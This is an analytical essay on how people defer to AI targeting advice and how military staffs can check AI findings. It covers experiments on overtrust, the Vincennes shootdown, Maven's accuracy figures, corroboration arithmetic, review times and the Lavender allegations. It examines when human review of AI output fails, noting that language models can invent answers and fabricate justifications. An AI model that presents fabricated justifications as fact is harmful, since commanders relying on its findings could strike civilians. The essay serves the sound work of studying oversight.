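The West Point researchers measured errors in rounds where people could compare the advice with the picture. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers could not make that comparison, and they deferred to the advice much more often.

In the first of two experiments, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight gray images one after another, for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

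The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their final decision about the missile went against their first identification in 61.9 percent. The second figure includes both people who held fire after first identifying an enemy and people who fired after first identifying civilians.

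Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it to begin with, and changing it did not make them more confident. Participants deferred more to the robot if they considered it intelligent, but its physical presence made no difference.

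"Overtrust" is a fair description of the result, since participants would have done better to ignore the robot. But their individual decisions are harder to call unreasonable, because they were unsure what they had seen and had no feedback on anyone's accuracy, and the experimenters had introduced the robot as a partner that would help.

The 58.3 percent and the cadets' 8.3 percent are not directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the West Point figure includes rounds in which the AI and the cadet had made the same mistake. The people, the tasks and the adviser also differed. Still, the gap is large, and one plausible reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again. An officer who has the original imagery is in a similar position, while one who has only a summary has to rely on the system or on memory.

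### Advice on a moral choice

Some decisions have no correct answer to check advice against, such as how much danger to soldiers to accept to protect civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such a choice given to 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19. The cadets spent three months in a simulated command center with an assistant that helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

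At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five options, which ranged from letting all 6 million soldiers die to save the civilians to letting all 4 million civilians die to save the soldiers. The options in between split the deaths between the two groups. The assistant then recommended, in writing, minimizing the total number of deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

Thirty of the 62 cadets, or 48 percent, moved toward that advice. The rate was 48.8 percent with the robot and 47.6 percent with the human, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction.

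The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues recommend that an AI adviser present competing values together instead of arguing for one at a time.

This is evidence of influence but not of automation bias, because neither recommendation was factually wrong. The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. A commander's adviser could have a similar effect by choosing which consideration to mention last, without inventing any facts.

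### Less time to decide

Commanders may also have little time to question advice. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Those with 12 seconds were less likely to notice when the advice was wrong, according to a summary of the result by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*.

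Time pressure can impair judgment even when people don't use AI. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey, which Salatino and colleagues also describe, cutting the time from 9 seconds to 4.5 affected performance whether or not people had an automated aid. To attribute errors under time pressure to reliance on AI, a researcher has to show that people lose more accuracy with the aid than without it.

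Salatino and colleagues tested their expectation that time pressure would make people rely more on AI advice and change their decisions. In their experiment, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Only the kind of scenario significantly affected the rate of attacks. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where there was no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and in 60 percent of those that posed a moral conflict.

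Participants did feel less responsible with AI advice: on a scale from −100 to 100, their feeling of responsibility averaged 75 without it and 69 with it. It was also about 2 points lower under the shorter time limit. These were small declines from a high level, and participants who felt slightly less responsible did not attack more often. But with only 36 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on decisions.

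### What happened on the USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing 290 people.

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from the case. Kahn and colleagues say the crew overruled a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, says that Aegis mislabeled the airliner with a fighter jet icon and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shootdown. The Navy's investigation contradicts both accounts.

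Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis tracked and many of the operators' button presses.

Aegis provided the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, along with the code from its transponder, a device that answers radio queries about an aircraft's identity. These data were correct, and showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that no one had ever advertised Aegis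 as able to identify the type of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

The fighter label came from the crew. About three minutes after takeoff, a separate display showed the identification supervisor a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use. The crew associated that particular code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14. A crew member then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen that the captain and senior officers watched.

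The code had probably come from a different aircraft. When the supervisor selected the airliner, the display began checking for codes near Bandar Abbas. It kept checking there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away, because an operator had to move the search area by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. Aegis's own record of the airliner never contained it.

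A second mistake followed when the airliner was about 15 miles away. The petty officer coordinating tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although the data showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defense passed the report on without looking at the readout directly in front of him, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who made the report. The large screen could not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, while also directing the fight against the gunboats.

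The Vincennes case is a poor example of someone preferring their own judgment to an algorithm's. Aegis had not identified the plane as an airliner, so there was no such identification to reject, and Rogers trusted his crew's reports. Kahn and colleagues are right, though, that Aegis held accurate information that the crew did not use properly. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported at the time that the crew had misinterpreted the system's data.

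Crootof is right that the screen showed a false fighter label and that people accepted it despite contrary data, but a person had put it there. The equipment contributed by making it easy to match a signal with the wrong aircraft, and Fogarty recommended changes to both displays. Navy medical specialists pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Scenario fulfillment is closer to confirmation bias than to deference to a machine.

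The officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about which error mattered most. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The military was investigating its own conduct, and Crowe's view was more favorable to the captain. The tapes are stronger evidence than either opinion, and sailors on a nearby ship, the USS Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing and sending a Mode III code.

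### Commanders and their staffs

Unlike the cadets and volunteers in the experiments, Rogers had a staff who searched the data, interpreted it and told him what they thought it meant. A staff can catch an AI system's mistake because several people have a chance to notice it. But on the Vincennes, each person relied on the one before, and one operator's misreading became an announcement, then a label on a screen and finally part of the case for firing. Experiments on individuals can't show whether a staff is more likely to catch an AI system's mistake or pass it on. Kahn and colleagues propose testing teams in the laboratory, as well as noncommissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers.

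Cadets may resemble the junior analysts who look at an image and confirm or discard a label, so the West Point results apply more directly to that job than to command. A commander usually receives the conclusion later, from a trusted subordinate, and may not know which part of it came from software. Without knowing that, even an officer who is wary of AI can't apply that caution. In the experiments, people always knew whether their adviser was supposed to be an AI or a human.

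Commanders can also put off a decision and ask for more evidence, which these experiments did not allow. Holbrook's volunteers might have deferred to the robot less often if they had been able to see the symbols again, and a commander who insists on seeing the evidence may do better than they did. Experiments that allow delay but penalize it could test whether commanders do insist when a target is about to move and their staff has already agreed.

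Kahn and colleagues point out that an organization's standing procedures could also require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such procedures would accept wrong findings without showing any personal bias, and training that officer to be more skeptical would not change the procedures.

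## How an AI finding can be checked before an operation

Before acting on an AI finding, a commander needs to know how reliable the system is in similar conditions and whether this particular finding is true. Testers measure reliability in advance by running the system on many examples whose answers they already know. Analysts check the finding by examining the evidence for that target. The commander needs both checks because a system that is usually right can still mark a school as a headquarters, and one with a poor record may still identify a particular building correctly.

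### Measuring reliability

To test a detection model, testers gather pictures that its developers did not use for training. People label every object in the pictures, and the testers compare the model's flags with those labels. They need at least two figures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

A model's recall, the share of real targets it finds, can be much higher than its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a model examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It finds 18 of the targets (90 percent) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 objects (5 percent). Only 18 of the 67 flags the analyst sees (27 percent) are correct. Yet the model sorted 949 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate.

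Precision also depends on how common real targets are. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were real targets, the same model would produce 180 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 82 percent. A model will therefore have higher precision in a test on pictures full of tanks than over farmland with few tanks. Small tests also leave a model's true detection rate uncertain. If a model finds 18 of 20 tanks in snow, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

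### The 60 percent figure for Maven

Bloomberg published the best-known figure for Maven's accuracy in early 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats both numbers. An article on the news platform Nordot also repeats them, and adds that the object was a tank and that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow.

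Neither article says how many pictures the testers used or how often Maven saw a tank where there was none. The 60 percent is probably the share of tanks that Maven found, like the 90 percent in the example above. It doesn't give the chance that a Maven flag is right.

The same ambiguity may explain why accounts of Maven's first months disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* put accuracy at about 80 percent a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true, because a model could recognize 80 percent of the objects present and still be wrong in most of its detections.

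Accuracy also changed sharply from place to place. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent success rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A detection model learns which image patterns went with each label during training, not a general concept of a person that would apply against a new background.

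The differences can be as ordinary as more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, examples that Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran Maven, gave in remarks quoted by IBTimes UK. He wanted the first five days of any deployment to be used for refining the algorithm. In Ukraine the models performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Enemy soldiers who learn what the software detects can also deliberately cover their vehicles or build decoys, and earlier tests will not have included any new tricks they try.

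Developers can respond by retraining the model. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes American staff in 2022 gathering new satellite pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv and having companies retrain the algorithms overnight. After each retraining, the old test results come from a model that is no longer in use. Retraining also did not eliminate wrong detections. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten per square kilometer long after it arrived in Ukraine, so a search of 100 square kilometers would leave analysts with 1,000 to discard.

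The 60 percent figure is almost three years old, and the models have changed since. Manson herself told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Maven's early failures don't represent today's algorithms. But no newer accuracy figure seems to be public. In a keynote at the 2025 GEOINT Symposium, Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but then offered speed as the best measure of progress and reported that the models' time lags had improved by 80 percent in a year. The agency's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy", which is not a measurement. A commander should ask for the current model's results in the local terrain and season, and treat their absence as a reason for caution.

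### Who does the testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, with ordinary users in realistic conditions. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Software that recommends to a commander which building to hit therefore falls outside the department's main policy on lethal autonomy, although a wrong label can lead to the same strike as an error by an autonomous weapon.

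Testing such systems is hard even for a willing organization. Carol Kuntz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence And War* (June 2025) that the Pentagon lacked tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* likewise says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that staff cuts and reorganization had weakened the office that wrote the 2024 manual and affected its oversight of 173 weapons programs, Legis1 reports.

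Meanwhile, the time allowed for testing has become shorter. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that created a board with power to waive any testing requirement not set by statute. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. NGA's process for accrediting computer-vision models takes 90 days, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Vision models and language models need different tests, but it is hard to see why a language model, which can do far more, should need only a third of the time.

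War on the Rocks also cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark tests recall of training data, but a targeting staff needs to know how often a model's summary changes the meaning of the reports it was given. Testers could measure this by giving the model reports that contain known expressions of doubt, such as "possible headquarters", and counting how many remain in the summary.

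### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a confidence score to each finding. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 findings with a score of 0.9 will be right, which someone has to check against real results. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many networks reported more confidence than their accuracy justified, and that developers could correct much of this by adjusting the scores on test data. The correction may not hold when conditions change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that scores became less dependable as images and text differed more from the training data. Scores can therefore be least useful in new terrain, even though analysts especially want help there.

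The analyst also has to check what the score measures. A score of 0.9 for "military vehicle" reflects how closely an object resembles the pictures in the training set. It does not account for the chance that the vehicle is a wreck or that the building behind it changed hands years ago.

Units can also set a threshold and hide every finding that scores below it. A higher threshold removes false alarms but also hides some real targets, so the right setting depends on which mistake would do more harm. A commander may accept a low threshold and many false alarms over open sea with no civilian ships nearby, but the same threshold could lead to civilian deaths in a city.

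### Where the information came from

The first step in checking an individual finding is to establish where its information came from and how old it is. This can take less than a minute if the software shows when someone last compared a database entry with the place itself.

A detection can also be correct without supporting the conclusion people draw from it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that Barakat, a farm laborer in the vehicle, lost an arm and two friends riding with him died. Barakat says they were going home from an olive press, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second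 review.

The vehicle was there, whatever that review found. The detection did not establish who was inside, and a more accurate vehicle detector would not have either. Shabibi found no evidence that early use of Maven reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so it is impossible to work out how much harm, if any, Maven caused.

### How much a second source adds

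The next check is whether a different kind of source corroborates the finding. In the example with 1,000 objects, the model flagged 67, and 18 of those flags were right. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags and only two or three of the 49 mistaken ones. Of the roughly 19 flags that passed both checks, 87 percent would be right.

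Before any check, the odds that an object is a real target are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The model is 18 times as likely to flag a real target as any other object (90 percent against 5 percent), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49. An independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or a probability of 87 percent. If the second source contradicts the flag, the chance that the object is a real target falls to about 4 percent.

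Multiplying the odds again is valid only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both rely on the same outdated database, the second repeats the first one's answer and adds no evidence. Partial overlap also makes the second check less useful. If about half of the 49 false flags come from old records that both checks use, the second check will confirm all of those and remove most of the others.

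| Second check | Flags left | Real targets among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| Fully independent | About 19 | About 16 | 87% |
| Shares the source of half the false flags | About 42 | About 16 | 39% |
| Reads the same outdated database | 67 | 18 | 27% |

The independent check also rejects about two of the 18 real targets, so the two checks together find 81 percent of the real targets instead of 90 percent. A commander facing missile launchers might decide that this misses too many, but the loss seems well worth accepting when the target is a building in a city.

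In May 1999, the US military bombed the wrong building after several checks that were not independent. American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, when they meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state who explained the bombing to the Chinese government, said that an officer had used a flawed method to work out the agency's location. Reviewers found no conflict because they compared the proposed target with databases that still listed the embassy at its former address, a process Pickering called circular.

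Analysts can check whether the reports behind an AI finding are independent by tracing each one to its first observation. Two intelligence reports may look independent when the second writer relied on the first, and a language model that combines them into one paragraph could hide the connection. A radio intercept and a photograph, by contrast, usually fail for different reasons. The software would help more if it listed the original sensor and date beside every claim.

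### Looking for contrary evidence

Analysts trying to corroborate an AI finding can end up looking for anything that fits it. An analyst who expects a headquarters will notice the aerials on the roof, although schools and apartment blocks have aerials too. It is better to ask what the building would look like if the AI's label were wrong. If it were a school, for example, children should arrive in the morning and few vehicles should be there at night. The analyst can then check stored drone video for those signs.

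A lack of evidence against an AI finding supports it only if the sensors could have detected such evidence. A satellite picture taken on a Friday, part of the weekend in Iran, will show no children at a school even if the school is in use.

### Target vetting and target validation

In US doctrine, a proposed target then goes through two formal reviews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe both in their targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, whose 2013 edition is public. In target vetting, reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate. They examine the target's identity and location and what it does for the enemy, and a command can ask national intelligence agencies to take part. In target validation, reviewers check whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

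An abandoned headquarters with an accurate file can pass vetting but may fail validation, because destroying it would achieve nothing. A false label that gets through vetting is more dangerous. The lawyers and planners who validate the target usually work from the same file, so they can apply the law correctly to a false description of the building.

How far these checks bind a commander depends on the check and on the kind of target:

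| Check | What it can catch | Status in public US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Outdated records | Belongs to vetting, with no fixed age limit |
| A second kind of source | Errors peculiar to one sensor | No fixed number of sources; rules of engagement may add one |
| Search for contrary evidence | Conclusions reached too early | Left largely to the command |
| Target vetting | Inaccurate intelligence | Standard for planned targets, shorter for urgent ones |
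| Target validation | Unlawful or pointless strikes | Required for planned and urgent targets |
| Last look | Changes since the review | A precaution to take where feasible |

Joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The law of war allows no such exception to its ban on attacking civilians. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders also had to presume that people and objects were protected unless the available information indicated that they were military objectives. The manual sets no percentage for this, but it would be hard to argue that a flag with a 27 percent chance of being right is enough to overcome the presumption.

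The formal checks are weakest for urgent targets. When a missile launcher appears during an operation, the staff may have minutes to identify it and choose a weapon, and vetting is limited to what the people in the room can confirm. The 2013 edition also predates Maven. Its reviews apply whether a person or a program proposed the target, but they include no step for checking how well the program performs in local conditions.

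UK targeting doctrine divides the work between a legal adviser, who considers whether forces could strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser, who considers whether they should, according to Summers (2026) in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn local people against it. US validation also covers the commander's objectives, but a separate adviser has a clearer reason to object when everyone else is focused on the military gain. Britain has also ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. However, neither British adviser is responsible for verifying the target's label, so both may approve a strike in good faith when the label is false.

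### The last look

A final look at the target can catch what has changed since the reviews. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, the AI detected him in under a second.

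This is among the better arguments for using AI as a check, because the software is used to find reasons to stop a strike. A false alarm causes a short delay, while the same error in a search for targets could get people killed. The test involved only one video, though, and footage of an empty yard can't show who is inside the building. A last look also isn't possible before every strike, since clouds may cover the target or the drone may be needed elsewhere.

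### How long a review takes

All these checks take time. The 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran averaged one every 86 seconds, so a single commander reviewing them all would have had at most that long for each. If 100 reviewers had split the targets and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had 72 minutes per target. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so the actual time per target is unknown.

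Vetting targets before a war gives analysts time to corroborate the information, but a file that was accurate in January may be wrong by the end of February. The final check before a strike is therefore more important for targets prepared long in advance.

The planned pace is even faster. Whitworth said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. A cell of 20 people splitting that work would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that language models raised Maven's capacity from 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. An officer can look at an image and read the date on a record in 86 seconds, but sending a drone or asking another agency takes far longer.

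Kraus recounts that an officer quoted in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a trained analyst can confirm a column of tanks at a glance. Accepting a label is also different from approving a strike, although the two actions have become similar to perform. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, operators also approve or reject targets by clicking through a Maven screen called the Target Workbench.

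Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defense. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake but is too short to check where the information came from, so the rule would do little for decision-support systems even if Congress extended it to them.

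Reducing false flags would help more. In the example with 1,000 objects, analysts who spend ten minutes on each of the 67 flags need about 11 hours. If the model flagged 1 percent of the objects it should ignore, instead of 5 percent, there would be 28 flags, 65 percent of them right, and checking them would take less than five hours. A commander could use the saved time for better checks or for more targets. Summers argues that allied governments should make sure the technology that speeds up targeting also improves oversight.

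### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed allegations of very short reviews concern Lavender, the Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing little more than approving it. The officers said the main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

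The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. The military also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

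Both accounts could be accurate, because the statement describes what the rules required, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. The officers spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the process. The military has an interest in denying the charge and has not released records that would settle it. Computer logs could show how long analysts kept each file open and how often they rejected a name. Without such logs, the 20-second figure is credible testimony about some reviews, but it can't be treated as an average for the whole campaign.

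Abraham's sources also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a male police officer or a militant's brother, and the sources said that Lavender made errors of that latter kind.

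Longer reviews were possible in principle, even if commanders had accepted a known risk of error, as Kahn and colleagues think. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers on 12-hour shifts could finish in 26 days. If the reviews were as short as the officers said, it was probably partly because the army assigned few people to them and wanted to strike soon.

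### Explanations, second models and red teams

Developers often propose that AI systems explain their findings. A detection model could highlight the part of the picture that produced the label, and a language model could write out its reasons. Studies with civilian volunteers suggest that such explanations can make people more willing to follow the AI even when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and people did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

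Explanations can help when they make an AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the task was hard and the explanation made an error easy to see. For a targeting staff, a link to the original image and its date is probably more useful than a paragraph of reasons, particularly since language models can fabricate justifications, as CSET warns.

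Changing the order in which people see information may also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that slowed people down, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. An analyst could record a judgment of the image before the AI's yellow box appears. A command making 1,000 decisions an hour would be tempted to skip that step.

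A second AI model is an easy check to add, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. In the podcast with Bateman, Manson mentions asking a model to check its own answer as a possible guardrail, but that check is even less independent. A second model that analyzes radar data while the first analyzes photographs should be a better check, because both the evidence and the software differ.

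Red teams are groups that a commander appoints to argue against a plan or conclusion. Perry suggests that language models could "in theory" play devil's advocate, which would give every staff a critic unaffected by rank. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people thought more productively when facing someone who really disagreed than when facing someone playing the part. Staff may soon ignore a model that raises three objections to every target.

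Formal methods for weighing contrary evidence also have a mixed record. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use one such method or to work without it. Analysts who used it did not follow all the steps, and there was only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. It may also have made their judgments less consistent.

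These experiments suggest that aids that bring new evidence or make old evidence quicker to inspect help more than aids that only add argument about the same file, but none of the experiments involved officers checking AI-generated targets. To test this, researchers could plant known errors in realistic target files, including an outdated record, and count how many of them a staff finds with each kind of aid.

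### CSET's recommendations to commanders

CSET makes five recommendations for commanders who use AI decision-support systems. The first is to set when, where and in what context their forces may use a system, and to prepare those forces to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. For example, a commander could allow a detection model in the desert and suspend it when snow falls, or require a higher confidence score near a town. Test results can guide these decisions if the tests covered those conditions.

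CSET also wants thorough training for operators, formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification for their units. The units would share performance figures with data scientists and testers so that testing continues after the system enters service. Continued testing matters more now that the Pentagon replaces the models inside its systems within months, and a unit's certification should arguably lapse when the model changes.

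The remaining recommendations would give each unit a responsible AI officer, similar to the safety officers who handle accidents, to document flaws in the system and mistakes by its users. If units also recorded the findings that analysts rejected, they could work out how often the system's flags are right in their own area, which the 60 percent figure for Maven does not measure.

CSET based these proposals on an analysis of how the systems work and fail, without a trial comparing units that follow them with units that don't. The proposals mostly concern the system's reliability and its users' competence. They set no minimum number of independent sources for a finding or minimum time to review it, so a certified unit with well-trained operators could still approve a target based on one old database entry.

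## Who gets credit and blame in experiments

A commander can check an AI finding thoroughly and still strike the wrong building. In the example with 1,000 objects, flags that passed two independent checks were right 87 percent of the time, so about 13 of every 100 strikes on such flags would hit something that was not a real target. The commanders in those 13 cases would have had the same evidence as those in the other 87 and would have decided equally well, but other people may rate their decisions as worse. Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well than when the patient did badly. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

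When an AI system contributed to the decision, people can also divide the credit or blame between the human and the software. The claim that they do so asymmetrically can mean three different things:

- Observers give the AI more credit for a success than blame for a failure.
- The human keeps the blame for failures but loses the credit for successes to the AI.
- People blame the AI for failures, while the credit for its successes goes to the commander.

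To test these claims, researchers need ratings of both the human and the AI, after both a success and a failure. They also need a comparison in which the human acted without the AI, because otherwise they can't tell how much credit or blame the human lost or kept by using it. One experiment about driving comes close to meeting these requirements. The military experiments asked observers only about failures or disputed decisions, so they can show who gets the blame but not who would get the credit.

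### Credit for avoiding a crash

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to judge a driver who had an AI warning system. Each person read one version of a story in which the driver came to a junction in poor visibility as a car with priority approached from the right. The AI assistant was either active or inactive. When active, it advised the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ended in a crash for 388 people and without one for the other 358. Participants then rated whether the driver and the assistant were each responsible, on scales from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

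Participants rated the active AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when it happened (margin of error 75 to 96 points). Their ratings of the driver differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes.

| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating with the AI active, compared with inactive | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| AI's rating when active, compared with inactive | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |
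| Active AI compared with its driver | 68 points lower | 14 points higher |

Observers here clearly gave the AI more credit than blame. The evidence that the human keeps the blame and loses the credit is weaker. The driver lost more responsibility for the good outcome (43 points) than for the bad one (28 points), but the margins of error overlap, and the 28-point drop means the driver did not keep all the blame. The ratings are evidence against the idea that people blame the AI for failures and credit the human for its successes.

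The 86-point gap may not reflect outcome bias. Longin and colleagues ran the two endings as separate stages with separate recruitment, so people were not randomly assigned to an ending. The two groups were similar in age and education and rated the driver almost identically, so differences between them are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more serious problem is that the assistant seems to have done its job in both endings, and the outcome depended on what the driver did with the warning. The warning helped prevent the crash when the driver used it, but it did not cause the crash when the driver failed to use it. People who gave the AI less responsibility for the crash may simply have been reasoning about causes.

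The military equivalent would be an AI that correctly marks a headquarters, followed by a strike that hits or misses. The experiment does not show how people would judge an AI that marked a school as a headquarters.

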